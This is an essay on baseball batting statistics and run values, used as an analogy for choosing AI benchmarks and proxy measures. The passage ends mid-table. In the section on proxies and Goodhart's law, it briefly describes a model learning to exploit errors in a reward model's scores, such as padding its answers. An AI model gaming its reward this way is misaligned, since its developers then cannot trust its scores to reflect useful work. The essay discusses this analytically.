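# Batting average, runs and AI benchmarks: what baseball's change of statistic shows about choosing proxy measures

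## Runs, batting average and AI benchmarks: the terms and the question

Batting average is the share of a baseball player's official turns at bat that end in a hit. Clubs, newspapers and fans have ranked hitters by it since the 1870s, and for about a century it was the statistic that mattered most to them. But teams win by scoring runs, and a batter can help produce runs in ways that batting average leaves out. Analysts eventually worked out how much it leaves out, and in the early 2000s some clubs began to choose players by other statistics.

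AI developers rank their models in a similar way. A model works through a fixed set of tasks, a rule turns its answers into a score, and the score stands in for something harder to observe, such as whether the model does useful and correct work. Does the baseball episode offer a tested way to notice when such a score no longer reflects the ability it is meant to measure?

### Three outs and four bases

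Two teams of nine take turns to bat. While one bats, the other spreads out over the field, and its pitcher throws the ball toward a batter at home plate. Home plate and three other bases mark the corners of a square. A player who gets round all four legally scores one run, and Baseball Canada's *Official Baseball Rules* (2024) give each team's objective as scoring more runs than the opponent. Few players get round in one go. More often a batter stops at first or second base and waits there, as a runner, for a chance to advance when later batters hit the ball.

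The fielding team tries to get batters and runners out. A batter is out if a fielder catches the hit ball before it lands, if the fielders get the ball to first base before the batter arrives, or if the batter gets three strikes (roughly, swings that miss or good pitches not swung at). After three outs, the batting team's turn, called a half-inning, ends. Runners still on base don't score, and the other team bats.

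A full game gives each team nine of these turns, or 27 outs. There is no game clock and no limit on the number of batters, so a team can keep batting until its third out. This makes outs the scarce resource. FanGraphs' *OBP*, a glossary page on a baseball analysis website, accordingly ranks not making an out as the most important thing a batter can do.

If every batter on a team has the same chance *p* of reaching base, and we ignore outs that runners make later, the team will send up an average of 27 / (1 − *p*) batters in a game. FanGraphs rates a *p* of .320 as average and .390 as excellent. A team of nine average batters would therefore get about 39.7 turns at bat, and a team of nine excellent ones about 44.3, or four or five more.

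### Four ways to score a hitter

A batter gets a hit by striking the ball and reaching base without the help of a fielder's mistake. A hit can be a single, a double, a triple or a home run, worth one, two, three or four bases. A batter can also reach first base on a walk, when the pitcher throws four pitches outside the strike zone, or by being hit by a pitch. Hits, walks, times hit by a pitch and outs all count as plate appearances.

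Not every turn at the plate counts as an at-bat. The World Baseball Softball Confederation's *Official Rules of Baseball* (2025) exclude walks, hit batters, interference and two plays known as sacrifices. One of these, the sacrifice fly, is a caught ball that still lets a runner score.

Write H for hits, AB for at-bats, BB for walks, HBP for times hit by a pitch and SF for sacrifice flies. The four statistics are then:

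- Batting average: AVG = H / AB
- On-base percentage: OBP = (H + BB + HBP) / (AB + BB + HBP + SF)
- Slugging percentage: SLG = (singles + 2 × doubles + 3 × triples + 4 × home runs) / AB
- On-base plus slugging: OPS = OBP + SLG

The Baseball Canada rulebook gives the first three formulas. Its list of percentages for scorers to compute does not include OPS, but television broadcasts now display OPS prominently, according to City Journal.

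Two invented batters, A and B, each have 50 plate appearances. A has 40 at-bats, 8 walks, 1 hit by pitch and 1 sacrifice fly. A's 12 hits are 7 singles, 3 doubles and 2 home runs. B never walks and hits 15 singles.

| | Batter A | Batter B |
|---|---|---|
| AVG | 12 / 40 = .300 | 15 / 50 = .300 |
| OBP | 21 / 50 = .420 | 15 / 50 = .300 |
| SLG | 21 / 40 = .525 | 15 / 50 = .300 |
| OPS | .945 | .600 |
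| Outs made | 29 | 35 |

A and B have the same batting average, but A made six fewer outs in the same number of turns, and A's hits were worth 21 bases to B's 15. They tie because batting average ignores walks and hit batters and counts all types of hit equally. Major League Baseball's own definition, *Batting Average (AVG)*, notes both faults. As early as 1916, the magazine writer F. C. Lane compared using batting average to counting a man's money by putting "nickels, dimes, quarters and fifty-cent pieces on the same basis" (quoted in American Heritage's *Baseball Statistic*, 2025).

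The other statistics each fix part of this. OBP counts walks but still treats every way of reaching base alike, so a player with two singles in four turns scores .500 and a player with one home run in four scores .250, as FanGraphs points out. SLG weights hits by the number of bases but leaves out walks. Its weights are only approximate, since a double is not worth exactly twice as much as a single in runs, according to MLB's *Slugging Percentage (SLG)*. OPS adds two fractions with different denominators, so the total is not a share of anything. None of the four statistics is based on the run value of a walk or a double, although that value can be calculated.

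### Why the scorers left walks out

The people who built the statistic had reasons for the choices that look careless today. According to Hershberger (2018), in *How Bases on Balls were Scored*, the earliest baseball averages were outs per game and runs per game, the second taken directly from cricket. Henry Chadwick, the leading baseball journalist of the period, saw that runs were a poor guide to a single player, because a batter who reaches base usually needs teammates to bring him home. He first tried counting the total bases a player made on hits, which is close to slugging percentage, but soon switched to counting hits alone. Fielding in 1867 was so erratic that a scorer could seldom tell whether a batter had earned second base or reached it because of a throw to the wrong man, but could more easily judge whether he had earned first.

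Scorers still divided hits by games, which was unfair to players who came to bat less often. On March 11, 1871, the *New York Clipper* printed a letter from its correspondent H. A. Dobson proposing that they divide by times at bat instead, so that a player's record would account for how many chances he had. Protoball's *National Association Urged to Adopt Modern Batting Average*, an entry in an online chronology of early baseball, identifies the worked example at the end of the letter as the first published calculation of the modern average.

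MacLean (2025) writes in *A Quick History of Offensive Baseball Statistics* that Chadwick preferred Dobson's formula and adopted it. But Hershberger finds that nobody acted on the idea at first, that several clubs took it up in 1874, and that Chadwick had to keep printing the older average in his annual guide because some scorers did not supply the data. Both accounts can be true if Chadwick approved of the formula before he could use it. By 1876 every club in the new National League was calculating hits per at-bat.

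Dobson's version counted a walk as a failed turn. This mattered little while pitchers gave up fewer than one walk a game, as they did through most of the 1870s, and everybody regarded a walk as the pitcher's error. The league took walks out of at-bats in 1877. For the 1887 season only, it scored them as hits at the request of the players' brotherhood, which argued that the change would reward the batter, punish the pitcher and remove a cause of quarrels between captains and players, presumably because captains wanted men on base and batters wanted hits. From 1888 the average ignored walks again. By then walks were rising toward the modern level of about three a game, so leaving them out of the formula mattered more.

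### Outcome, proxy and benchmark

Runs are baseball's outcome, meaning what a team ultimately wants, or close to it, since teams want runs in order to win games. Batting average is a proxy, a quantity that people measure or reward in place of the outcome. Chadwick's complaint explains why anyone needs a proxy when the scoreboard already shows the outcome. Several players usually contribute to each run, but a club hires players one at a time.

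For an AI system, the outcome is useful and correct work, which no scoreboard records. The usual proxy is a benchmark. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) uses a definition with two main parts: test datasets, separate from the data used to train the model, and a metric, the rule for judging how far an output succeeded. The metric usually reduces the results to one number, and the field generally treats the model with the best number as the state of the art. The simplest metric, accuracy, is the number of right answers divided by the number of questions asked. Batting average is the same kind of ratio, and both count every success equally.

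It is easy to confuse a number with the thing it stands for. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) warns that evaluators who do so lose the ability to judge whether the metric is appropriate. Warden (2025), in *All AI Benchmarks are Wrong, but some are Useful*, gives an example from Google. Google Translate had a feature for translating signs and menus through a phone's camera, and on test datasets it scored higher than the model in Word Lens, an app whose team Google had acquired. Consumers still preferred Word Lens, which surprised the product managers. This is one participant's recollection, without figures, but the problem is the same as with batting average, in that a higher score need not mean a better result. A senior colleague had already told Warden that app store ratings were the only metric that mattered. Those ratings may be a better proxy than test scores,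 but they are still a proxy.

Some proxies also shape the systems they score. Developers train a reward model to score outputs, often by showing it pairs of answers and which of the two people preferred. They then repeatedly adjust another model to produce outputs that score highly, and that model can learn to exploit any error in the scores. A benchmark influences development less directly, through the people who want to do well on it. Wei, in *Successful language model evals*, describes benchmarks as incentives for the research community and argues that a key job of a team's leader is to say which one to optimize.

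### Two ways for a proxy to fail

Goodhart's law is the usual name for what goes wrong under such pressure. Its popular wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The British economist Charles Goodhart made the original observation about monetary policy in the 1970s. People often cite the law for any misleading score, which conflates two different failures.

A proxy can mislead from the start, even if no one exploits it. Batting average left out walks before any club paid players for a high average. The data needed to find such an error exist from the first season, and a better formula removes it.

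A proxy can also be sound until someone rewards it. In old records, batters who walked a lot may well have been the best judges of pitches. If clubs then paid batters purely for walks, a batter could earn more by never swinging, and the walk total would stop indicating good judgment. Similarly, a reward model may learn, correctly, that longer answers tend to be better, and a model trained on its scores may then learn to pad. The old data would not have revealed either problem, because the behavior that causes it did not exist yet. A new formula may help until people or systems adapt to that one too.

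A single gap between score and outcome does not show which failure caused it. The test sets in the Google story might have missed something users cared about from the beginning, or engineers might have tuned the older model to those test sets until the scores stopped meaning much. Telling these apart requires measuring both score and outcome before and after the reward was introduced. Even then, the cause may be unclear, because a proxy can also get worse when the world around it changes, without anyone gaming it, as the history of the walk shows.

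### What earlier comparisons claim

At least two writers have already compared baseball statistics with AI evaluation, and both drew on *Moneyball*. Michael Lewis's book, later made into a film, describes how the Oakland Athletics and their general manager, Billy Beane, found good players whom other clubs undervalued.

In *Moneyball, Moore's Law, and the Inevitability of AI Progress*, Upadhyaya suggests that AI laboratories might develop private evaluations that are better proxies for intelligence than the public benchmarks, as Beane relied on on-base percentage while others looked at batting average. Upadhyaya cautions that a laboratory with a better measure may still need a great deal of computing power to benefit from it, since it was the richer Boston Red Sox who won championships with similar principles. Upadhyaya also argues that current methods will eventually exhaust any formal evaluation,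 which is hard to reconcile with the hope for better private ones. If developers can push any well-defined score to its maximum, a private score is as exposed to Goodhart's law as a public one. Upadhyaya does not address whether capability rises with the score.

Above the Law's *Benchmarks And Outcomes* is a 2024 column by Ken Crutchfield, an executive at Wolters Kluwer, which sells information products to lawyers. It responds to a Stanford study of AI tools for legal research in which, by Crutchfield's account, one query in six produced a hallucination, meaning an answer that did not reflect current law. Crutchfield objects that a wrong answer may still point a lawyer toward a search that finds the right one, and that nobody has measured how often junior lawyers get the law wrong using older tools. He concludes that outcomes matter more than benchmarks. His employer has a commercial interest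 in that conclusion, but his objection is fair and could be settled with data, which the column does not provide.

Neither piece tests the comparison, and no study that does so has come to light. A test would have to put the same three questions to a batting statistic and to an AI benchmark:

1. Does the scoring rule give each event its right value? In baseball the events are singles, walks, outs and so on, and the unit is runs. In an AI test they are right answers, wrong answers and admissions of not knowing.
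2. Does the score track the outcome? Teams that do better on the statistic should score more runs, and models that do better on the benchmark should do better work. For AI this includes construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the capability it is said to measure. It is often in doubt: Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks and concluded that very few offer rigorous evaluations.
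3. Does the score still track the outcome once people reward it, or once conditions change?

The answers can differ. Slugging percentage gives a double the wrong value, but it may still track runs from team to team, because teams that hit many doubles tend to be good at scoring anyway. A statistic that closely matched runs over fifty past seasons may stop matching them once clubs start paying players for it. Similarly, a reward model that agrees with human judges on ordinary answers may disagree with them on answers that another model has learned to write to get a high score from it.

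## Working out what each batting event is worth in runs

Judging whether a batting statistic values each event correctly requires first working out what each event is worth. FanGraphs' *Foundations of Batting Analysis* traces the earliest attempt to do this back to March 1916, when F. C. Lane, editor of *Baseball Magazine*, published the article in which he compared hits to coins.

In *Why the System of Batting Averages Should Be Changed*, Lane (1916) proposed that a hit should count for the runs it produces on average, over a season and in ordinary conditions, because teams make hits in order to score runs. He didn't want to value each hit by what happened to follow it. Many singles come with two out and lead to nothing, and in almost every game some single brings in a run, but the batters did the same thing in both cases.

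Lane put his complaint to John Heydler, the secretary of the National League. Heydler agreed that counting a single and a home run alike was inaccurate, but said that no other system had ever seemed practical. The difficulty was deciding how much a home run was worth compared with a single. Lane took this as a concession, reasoning that the league would have no argument left if somebody could work out the values.

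Lane had no data, so he guessed. A run takes four bases, so he valued each base at a quarter of a run. A single moves the batter one base, and he supposed that a third of the time it also moved a runner, usually by two bases. That made a single worth about .40 runs. When he tried his values on a practice game, they added up to 7.75 runs, but the team had scored five. Runners stranded on the bases accounted for 2.25 runs of the difference. He blamed the rest on values that were too high, so he cut the single to .30 and the double from .65 to .60. He left the triple at .90 and the home run at about 1.15.

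Lane used these numbers to compare two National League hitters from 1915. Jake Daubert batted .301, and Lane credited him with 120 singles, 21 doubles, 8 triples and 2 home runs, worth about 58 runs. Gavvy "Cactus" Cravath batted only .285, but his 87 singles, 31 doubles, 7 triples and 24 home runs were worth about 79, so the official statistic ranked the two men in the wrong order.

Lane's figures for Daubert are slightly inconsistent. He lists 151 hits in 544 at-bats, an average of .278, but a .301 hitter would have had about 164 hits. If the missing 13 were singles, Daubert's calculated total rises to 62 runs, still 17 behind Cravath. Lane also saw striking confirmation in the runs Daubert and Cravath actually scored, 62 and 89, but this is weak evidence because a player's runs depend heavily on who bats after him. Chadwick had given up on runs as a measure of players for that reason.

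### A thousand hits

During the 1916 season, Lane's magazine recorded 1,000 hits over a little more than 62 games: 789 singles, 122 doubles, 60 triples and 29 home runs. For each hit, it noted how far the batter got, whether he scored, and how far he moved any runners ahead of him. If the fielders later put him out and let a new batter reach first, a play called a fielder's choice, the magazine followed the new runner too.

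Lane published the results in January 1917 in *Why the System of Batting Averages Should Be Reformed*, with two ways of turning them into run values. One was his old method of counting each base as a quarter of a run. The other counted the runs that followed from each type of hit. Of the 789 men who singled, 182 went on to score. Their singles drove in another 163 runners, and 16 of the runners who replaced them on base scored. That makes 361 runs, or .457 per single. The same calculation gave .786 for a double, 1.15 for a triple and 1.551 for a home run. Lane preferred this second method, though he never properly explained why.

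Two months later he used the same method to estimate the value of a walk. The games included 283 walks, which he calculated had led to 72 runs, or .254 runs each. Walks had not counted toward batting average since 1888.

Lane based his value for a home run on a small sample of 29. FanGraphs points out that if five fewer of them had come with a runner on first, the value would have dropped from 1.551 runs to 1.379. Lane knew the sample was small and said he only meant to show what fuller records could achieve.

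Lane's method also counts some runs twice, a fault that a bigger sample would not have fixed. When one batter singles and the next drives him in with a double, the method credits the same run to both hits. It can also miss a hit completely. Thorn (1994), in *Sabermetrics*, describes an inning in which one batter reaches first on a fielding error, the next doubles him to third base, and the batter after that makes an out that lets him score. The standard records credit the first batter with a run scored and the third with a run batted in, but the second gets neither for his double, the only good piece of batting in the inning.

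Steve Mann, a later analyst, added runs scored to runs batted in over some 12,000 plate appearances and arrived at 2.63 runs for a home run. The figure is so high partly because this method counts the hitter's own run twice, as a run scored and as a run batted in, whereas Lane counted it only once.

### Lindsey's 24 situations

George Lindsey, a Canadian defense analyst, avoided the problem of dividing up credit for runs. He calculated how many more runs a team could expect just after a hit than just before it, so he didn't need to work out which runs the hit had led to.

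At any moment a half-inning has zero, one or two outs and one of eight arrangements of runners on the bases, which makes 24 possible situations. Lindsey needed to know how many runs teams went on to score from each. His data covered 6,399 half-innings from 1959 and 1960. According to FanGraphs, he followed the games by radio, on television or in person, but Albert's *Beyond Runs Expectancy* credits Lindsey's father with collecting the data.

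For each situation Lindsey worked out the probability that the team would score no more runs in the half-inning, exactly one, exactly two, and so on. With the bases empty and nobody out, those probabilities were 74.7%, 13.6% and 6.8% for the first three. Multiplying each number of runs by its probability and adding up gives the run expectancy, here .461. (Analysts now simply average the runs that followed, and drop half-innings that stopped before the third out.) Albert reproduces the full set:

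| Runners on | No outs | One out | Two outs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | .46 | .24 | .10 |
| First | .81 | .50 | .22 |
| Second | 1.19 | .67 | .30 |
| Third | 1.39 | .98 | .36 |
| First and second | 1.47 | .94 | .40 |
| First and third | 1.94 | 1.12 | .53 |
| Second and third | 1.96 | 1.56 | .69 |
| All three | 2.22 | 1.64 | .82 |

The value of any single play follows by subtraction:

run value of a play = run expectancy after − run expectancy before + runs scored on the play

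When the first batter of an inning singles, his team's expected runs for the inning rise from .461 to .813, so the single is worth .352 runs. The same hit with two outs and nobody on is worth .12. A single that scores a runner from second with two outs is worth 1 + .22 − .30, or .92. A home run with the bases empty is worth exactly one run, because the team scores once and the bases and outs stay the same. The Tangotiger wiki's *Linear Weights* uses a more recent table to calculate the most valuable case, a home run with the bases full and two outs, as .117 − .815 + 4, or 3.302 runs.

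The subtraction also shows that a walk and a single are worth the same with nobody on base, because either one leaves the team with a man on first and no additional outs. A single is worth more when there are runners to advance. With two outs and a man on third, a walk is worth .17 runs, while a single that brings him home is worth .86.

Finally, Lindsey averaged the value of a single across the 24 situations, weighting each by how often it occurred, and got .41 runs. A double came to .82, a triple to 1.06 and a home run to 1.42. He had not tracked every runner's movements, so he used rules of thumb, such as that a runner on second always scores on a hit. FanGraphs judges that the resulting error was small. The larger problem was that he valued only hits, so the index of batting effectiveness he built from these numbers still gave no credit for a walk and no penalty for an out.

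### What an out costs

Pete Palmer, an engineer who worked on military radar, estimated the run value of each batting event using a 1978 computer simulation of major-league baseball since 1901. A walk was worth .33 runs and an out −.25. He and John Thorn published the values in *The Hidden Game of Baseball* in 1984. Palmer called the system linear weights because a player's total is the sum of his batting events, each multiplied by a fixed weight.

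An out reduces the runs a team can expect to score because it uses up part of the inning. In Lindsey's table, a team's expected runs for the inning drop from .46 to .24 when the first batter makes an out, though the bases are still empty. A strikeout with the bases full and one out lowers expected runs by .82. Thorn explains that the batter has taken a turn away from a teammate who might have batted with men on base.

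Tango on Baseball, an archive of articles by the analyst Tom Tango, splits each event's value into parts using data from 1974 to 1990. A single was worth .46 runs, with .25 from the batter getting on base and possibly scoring and .21 from moving other runners along. For a double the parts were .41 and .34, and for a home run 1.00 and .40. So a double is worth less than two singles because a batter who doubles is not twice as likely to score as one who singles. Lane's clerks had found much the same in 1916: 23% of the men who singled later scored, and 40% of those who doubled.

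Palmer chose the value of an out so that the run values of all events across the league add up to zero. A player's total is then the number of runs he was worth above or below an average batter. Lane's totals of 58 runs for Daubert and 79 for Cravath had no such baseline.

Palmer also used the simulation to compare periods. Between 1901 and 1977, a home run was always worth between 1.36 and 1.42 runs and a single between .45 and .50, while an out reduced scoring by .24 to .30 runs. Thorn calls this stability remarkable, since people had expected the home run to be worth more in modern baseball. Some of the stability may come from the method, though. Nobody had recorded how often runners went from first to third on a single in 1910, so Palmer filled such gaps with rates from World Series games, which FanGraphs dates to 1956–1960.

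### Five sets of values

By the 2000s, play-by-play records covered whole seasons. For *The Book*, published in 2007, Tango, Mitchel Lichtman and Andrew Dolphin repeated Lindsey's calculation using every game from 1999 through 2002. They no longer needed rules of thumb about where runners went, because the records showed it. The table compares their run values with the earlier ones, using figures that FanGraphs collected.

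| | Single | Double | Triple | Home run | Walk | Out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane 1917, by bases | .490 | .772 | 1.150 | 1.258 | – | – |
| Lane 1917, by runs | .457 | .786 | 1.150 | 1.551 | .254 | – |
| Lindsey 1963 | .41 | .82 | 1.06 | 1.42 | – | – |
| Palmer 1984 | .46 | .80 | 1.02 | 1.40 | .33 | −.25 |
| Tango, Lichtman and Dolphin 2007 | .475 | .776 | 1.070 | 1.397 | .323 | −.299 |

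Lane's values for home runs and walks differ most from the others. His method would be expected to give walks a low value, because it credited a walk with another man's run only when that man scored on the play, which requires the bases to be loaded. A walk that moves a runner from first to second also helps the team, but Lane gave no credit for that. The two values for an out differ partly because Palmer counted reaching base on an error as an out, while Tango and his co-authors gave it a separate value, .508.

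None of the five sets of estimates matches the weights in the familiar statistics. Batting average counts a home run the same as a single and slugging percentage counts it as four singles, but these estimates put its worth between about 2.6 and 3.5 singles.

The Tangotiger wiki warns against skipping the situations and using regression to find the weights that best reproduce teams' run totals, though this would be easier. It cites a regression on team seasons from 1954 to 1999 that put a double at .61 runs, well below the usual .8, and a sacrifice fly at .73. A sacrifice fly always brings in a run, so sacrifice flies and runs rise together, but most of the credit belongs to whoever put a man on third with fewer than two outs. The regression's weights fit the run totals but don't measure what each event contributes. Lindsey's subtraction avoids this problem because it values each play separately.

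### Two hitters

Take two invented players with 600 plate appearances each, and apply the 1999–2002 values.

| | Run value | Hitter A | A's runs | Hitter B | B's runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singles | .475 | 140 | 66.5 | 75 | 35.6 |
| Doubles | .776 | 25 | 19.4 | 28 | 21.7 |
| Triples | 1.070 | 2 | 2.1 | 2 | 2.1 |
| Home runs | 1.397 | 4 | 5.6 | 28 | 39.1 |
| Walks | .323 | 30 | 9.7 | 90 | 29.1 |
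| Outs | −.299 | 399 | −119.3 | 377 | −112.7 |
| Total | | 600 | −16.0 | 600 | +15.0 |

Hitter A bats .300 and Hitter B bats .261, but B is worth more to his team. B produces 15 more runs than an average batter, and A produces 16 fewer. Newspapers in 1916 or 1976 would still have made A look like a star and B like a hitter with a weakness. Palmer's rule of thumb was that ten extra runs bring a team about one extra win, so the 31-run gap between them is worth roughly three wins a season.

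Most of the gap between A and B comes from B's additional walks, which are worth 19 runs. His 22 fewer outs are worth almost 7. Counting hits alone, he leads by only 5 runs, because his 24 extra home runs barely outweigh A's 65 extra singles. Lane's original complaint was about the weights on hits, and correcting those would have recovered about a sixth of the gap in this case.

The ranking doesn't depend on the choice of values. Palmer's values put A at +2 and B at +34. Both totals are higher because his values subtract fewer runs for an out, but the gap is still 31 runs. Lane's 1917 figures, with his value for a walk included and nothing subtracted for outs, put B ahead by 25 runs.

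### From run values to wOBA

Totals such as −16 are awkward for people who grew up on averages. Tango therefore recast the run values as weighted on-base average, or wOBA, which looks like an on-base percentage. First he subtracted the value of an out from everything else. An out then counts as zero, a walk as .323 + .299 = .622, and a home run as 1.696. Then he raised all the weights by 15%, to bring the league's average wOBA into line with its average OBP. According to the Tangotiger wiki's *Weighted On Base Average*, this gives, per plate appearance:

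wOBA = (.72 × unintentional walks + .75 × times hit by a pitch + .90 × singles + .92 × times reached on an error + 1.24 × doubles + 1.56 × triples + 1.95 × home runs) / plate appearances

The 15% depends on the league's statistics. Stanford's *Derivation of the wOBA* gives the general rule, which is to multiply the unscaled version by the league's OBP divided by the league's average on that version.

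Hitter A has a wOBA of .316 and Hitter B one of .375. Dividing the difference by 1.15 and multiplying by 600 plate appearances converts it back to runs, giving a little under 31, as before. wOBA therefore contains the same information in a form that resembles the old averages.

### What averaging assumes

All of these systems give every single the same credit, whether it won a game or came with two outs, nobody on and a nine-run lead. Lindsey argued that this was justified because a batter does not create the situation he bats in. In his table, a double with the bases empty is worth .73 runs with no outs and .20 with two. A club hiring players has little reason to pay more for the first kind of double, because next year the same player may have different teammates batting ahead of him.

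This works only if a batter's chance of each kind of hit is the same in every situation, which Lindsey assumed explicitly. If some men reliably hit better when it mattered most, the averages would undervalue them. In 1977 Dick Cramer, a chemist who worked with Palmer, tested whether such hitters existed. Defector's *The Forgotten Men Behind The Ideas That Changed Baseball* recounts that he measured how far players had outperformed expectations in important moments in 1969 and checked whether the same men did so in 1970. He found no hint of a correlation. A small effect could go undetected in one pair of seasons, but a large and lasting one should have shown up.

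The assumption fails when a player or manager chooses when an event happens. Runners try to steal bases more often in close games, and Palmer changed his values for steals after another analyst, Dave Smith, pointed this out. Managers sometimes order a pitcher to walk a batter, generally when they think it will do little harm. Tango and his co-authors valued such a walk at .179 runs, little more than half the value of an ordinary walk.

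An event's average run value also depends on how much teams score. In *How are Runs Really Created*, Tangotiger imagines a softball league in which teams score 20 runs in seven innings. Each team sends 51 batters to the plate, and 30 of them reach base. Because two in three of those runners score anyway, a home run loses much of its advantage over a single. A dominant pitcher increases that advantage. In *Custom Linear Weights for Pitchers*, Tangotiger (2003) guesses that a batter who singles scores 27% of the time against a typical pitcher and under 20% against Pedro Martínez, so every event except the home run is worth less against Martínez.

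Within the major leagues the differences are modest. In 2008, according to Bill James Online, a leadoff single raised a team's expected runs from .521 to .900, a gain of .379 compared with Lindsey's .352. Analysts now recalculate the weights to account for the drift. *Swinging, Fast and Slow* (2025) uses weights from the 2022 to 2024 seasons, and *Comparing wins above replacement across baseball history* (2026) estimates a separate set for each league and season. Both keep Lindsey's principle that the same event gets the same weight whatever the situation.

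Lindsey also warned that his numbers described a "mythical situation in which all players are 'average'." A home run is worth a bit less from a team's first batter than from its fifth, who more often has runners on base. Ignoring this difference is tolerable, and arguably desirable, when judging players, because the aim is to separate a player's contribution from his teammates'.

### Late in the game

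A manager choosing a tactic, by contrast, knows the inning, the score, the runners and who bats next, and average run values leave out that information. He also wants to win the current game, and some runs help him do that more than others. *An Investigation of Strategies in Baseball* (Lindsey, 1963) found that the most valuable runs are the one that ties the score and the one that puts a team ahead. Other runs are worth slightly less early in the game, and less and less as it proceeds.

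Analysts account for the game situation with win expectancy, a team's chance of winning given the score, inning, outs and runners. *A Win-Expectancy Framework for Contextualizing Runs Batted In* (2025) reprints part of a table that Tango built from the 2010 to 2015 seasons. When the home team comes to bat in the first inning with the score tied, its chance of winning is .547. If the first batter reaches first base, that chance rises to .583. If the home team is already five runs ahead, the same event raises its chance only from .914 to .923. The gain in expected runs is the same in both cases, but the gain in the chance of winning is four times as large when the score is tied.

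In the last inning, an event's average run value can be a poor guide to how much it helps a team win. If the score is tied and the home team is batting with the bases full, a walk forces in the winning run, so it is worth as much as a home run, even though their average run values differ by more than a run.

The sacrifice bunt, in which the batter gives himself up to move a runner from first to second, is a less extreme case. With no outs, it lowers a team's expected runs from .81 to .67, so bunting habitually reduces scoring. But a home team that is tied in the ninth needs only one run, so it cares about the chance of scoring at all, which an average doesn't show. In Lindsey's data, teams averaged .461 runs an inning but scored in only a quarter of innings. Lindsey therefore kept the probability of scoring each number of runs, and combined these probabilities with the score and inning to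 work out when a bunt, a steal or an intentional walk makes sense for average players.

### Why nobody used it

In 1916 Heydler asked how anyone could compare a home run with a single. Lane gave him a usable answer within a year, but the official averages stayed the same. In 1923 the National League, with Heydler now its president, adopted slugging percentage, rather than Lane's measure, as a second official batting average. Its weights of one, two, three and four for singles, doubles, triples and home runs addressed the complaint that all hits counted the same, and setting them required no research.

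Lack of data is part of the explanation. Lane's sample of a little over 62 games included only 29 home runs, and nobody was keeping the play-by-play records that would have improved his estimate. When Palmer started putting old statistics on a computer in 1969, he had to punch cards for each player. He filled more than 100,000 of them over nearly two decades, using machines that belonged to his employers in the defense industry. Few other baseball fans had access to a computer.

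But a lack of data can't be the whole explanation. No one in authority wanted to know what each event was worth. One magazine had collected enough data in one summer to show that a walk was worth about a quarter of a run, and the league could have done the same on a larger scale. Lane had stressed that scorers would not need to trace the result of every hit forever. Once someone had found the average values, the sums were easy.

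Later attempts met the same indifference or never reached people in baseball. In 1954, the club executive Branch Rickey published new statistics in *Life* magazine, based on research by his statistician Allan Roth. He predicted that baseball people would eventually accept them because "they are bound to." Lindsey's paper appeared in an academic journal, *Operations Research*. *Evaluating Offensive Performance in Baseball* (Pankin, 1978) appeared in the same journal and ranked batters by a similar measure, the increase in expected runs they caused. Palmer wrote an article for a popular outlet, *The Sporting News*, ranking players by the wins they had added. According to Defector, the magazine dropped it as too complicated for fans.

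An audience for this work formed slowly, outside the professional game. Sixteen enthusiasts founded the Society for American Baseball Research, or SABR, in 1971, and most of them cared more about history than formulas. Palmer and Cramer started a statistical committee there in 1974 and were at first almost its only active members. According to SABR, Bill James reached a wider public when his annual *Baseball Abstract* became a best-seller after *Sports Illustrated* profiled him in 1981. When *The Hidden Game of Baseball* came out in 1984, it had readers who were ready for run values.

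Lane himself stayed obscure for longer. On December 24, 2003, *The Base on Balls* (Tangotiger, 2003) directed readers of Tangotiger's website to Lane's work on walks, and one reader proposed adding Lane to the history of linear weights as an "early, forgotten contributor." Tangotiger converted Lane's figures back into runs and found it hard to believe that the idea had taken so long to catch on.

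## How closely each batting statistic tracks runs scored

A statistic can give events the wrong values and still rise and fall with scoring, so run values alone don't show how misleading batting average was in practice. Analysts therefore compared the statistics with the runs whole teams scored, because the scoreboard doesn't show how many runs each batter produced.

### A century of team seasons

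In the FanGraphs article *When Slugging Percentage Beats On-Base Percentage*, baseball writer Rob Mains correlated each statistic with runs per game across all 2,198 major-league team seasons from 1914 through 2015. The right-hand column shows the squares of his correlations.

| Statistic | r | r-squared |
|---|---|---|
| AVG | .812 | .66 |
| SLG | .867 | .75 |
| OBP | .890 | .79 |
| OPS | .944 | .89 |

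The correlation, r, lies between −1 and 1. It is 1 if the teams fall exactly on a rising straight line in a plot of runs against the statistic, and 0 if there is no straight-line relationship. The square of r is the share of the variation in runs that a straight-line fit accounts for. Among these teams, batting average accounts for about two-thirds of the variation, and OPS for nearly nine-tenths.

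Batting average is therefore a mediocre proxy for runs, but still a useful one. It tracked runs more closely than isolated power (slugging percentage minus batting average), which correlated with runs at only .66.

Pooling a hundred years of baseball, though, can make a statistic seem to track runs more closely than it does within a season. Suppose two teams in a low-scoring season bat .240 and .250 and score 4.1 and 3.9 runs a game. Decades later, in a high-scoring season, two teams bat .280 and .290 and score 5.1 and 4.9. In both seasons the team with the higher average scored less. The correlation across all four teams is still .90, because averages and scoring both rose between the two seasons, but that doesn't help a club trying to outscore its rivals in the same season.

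Mains's single-season figures differ considerably from the pooled ones. In 2015, OBP correlated with runs at only .644 and SLG at .875. Each season's sample is small, at thirty teams, but SLG came out ahead in every season from 2002 through 2015. Starting the pool in 1939 instead of 1914 puts SLG ahead of OBP overall, while starting it earlier favors OBP. For 1901 to 2018, *Slugging percentage to the fore* (Mains, 2019) reports correlations of .89 for OBP, .84 for SLG and .82 for AVG. The early seasons raise OBP's correlation because home runs were rare then, with the New York Giants leading the majors in 1917 with 39.

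Pooling seasons from different eras can also make a statistic appear to track runs less closely than it does. Fielders made more errors in the 1920s and 1930s, as one of Mains's readers pointed out, so a team would have scored more runs then than a team with the same OBP today.

When Mains published the analysis at Baseball Prospectus, another reader argued that it should have looked for the combination of statistics that best matched runs instead of ranking them one at a time. Mains agreed that combinations match runs better, and defended SLG only as the best of the three statistics that a fan can work out by hand.

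### What batting average adds

In FanGraphs' *Triple-Slash Line Conundrum*, Ben Clemens tested AVG, OBP and SLG alone and in combination, using the 360 team seasons from 2010 through 2022, excluding the shortened 2020 season. AVG alone had an r-squared of .355 with runs scored, compared with .668 for OBP and .840 for SLG. OBP and SLG together had an r-squared of .885.

These figures don't show whether batting average contains information about scoring that OBP and SLG lack. To test this, Clemens predicted each team's runs from its OBP and SLG, then subtracted the prediction from the runs it actually scored. The difference is the residual. If batting average did contain extra information, teams with high averages should have beaten their predictions, or fallen short of them, more often than chance would explain. Clemens then repeated the test twice, leaving out OBP and then SLG instead of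 batting average.

| Statistic left out | r-squared of the other two | Share of residual variation it tracks | Share removed by adding it to the prediction |
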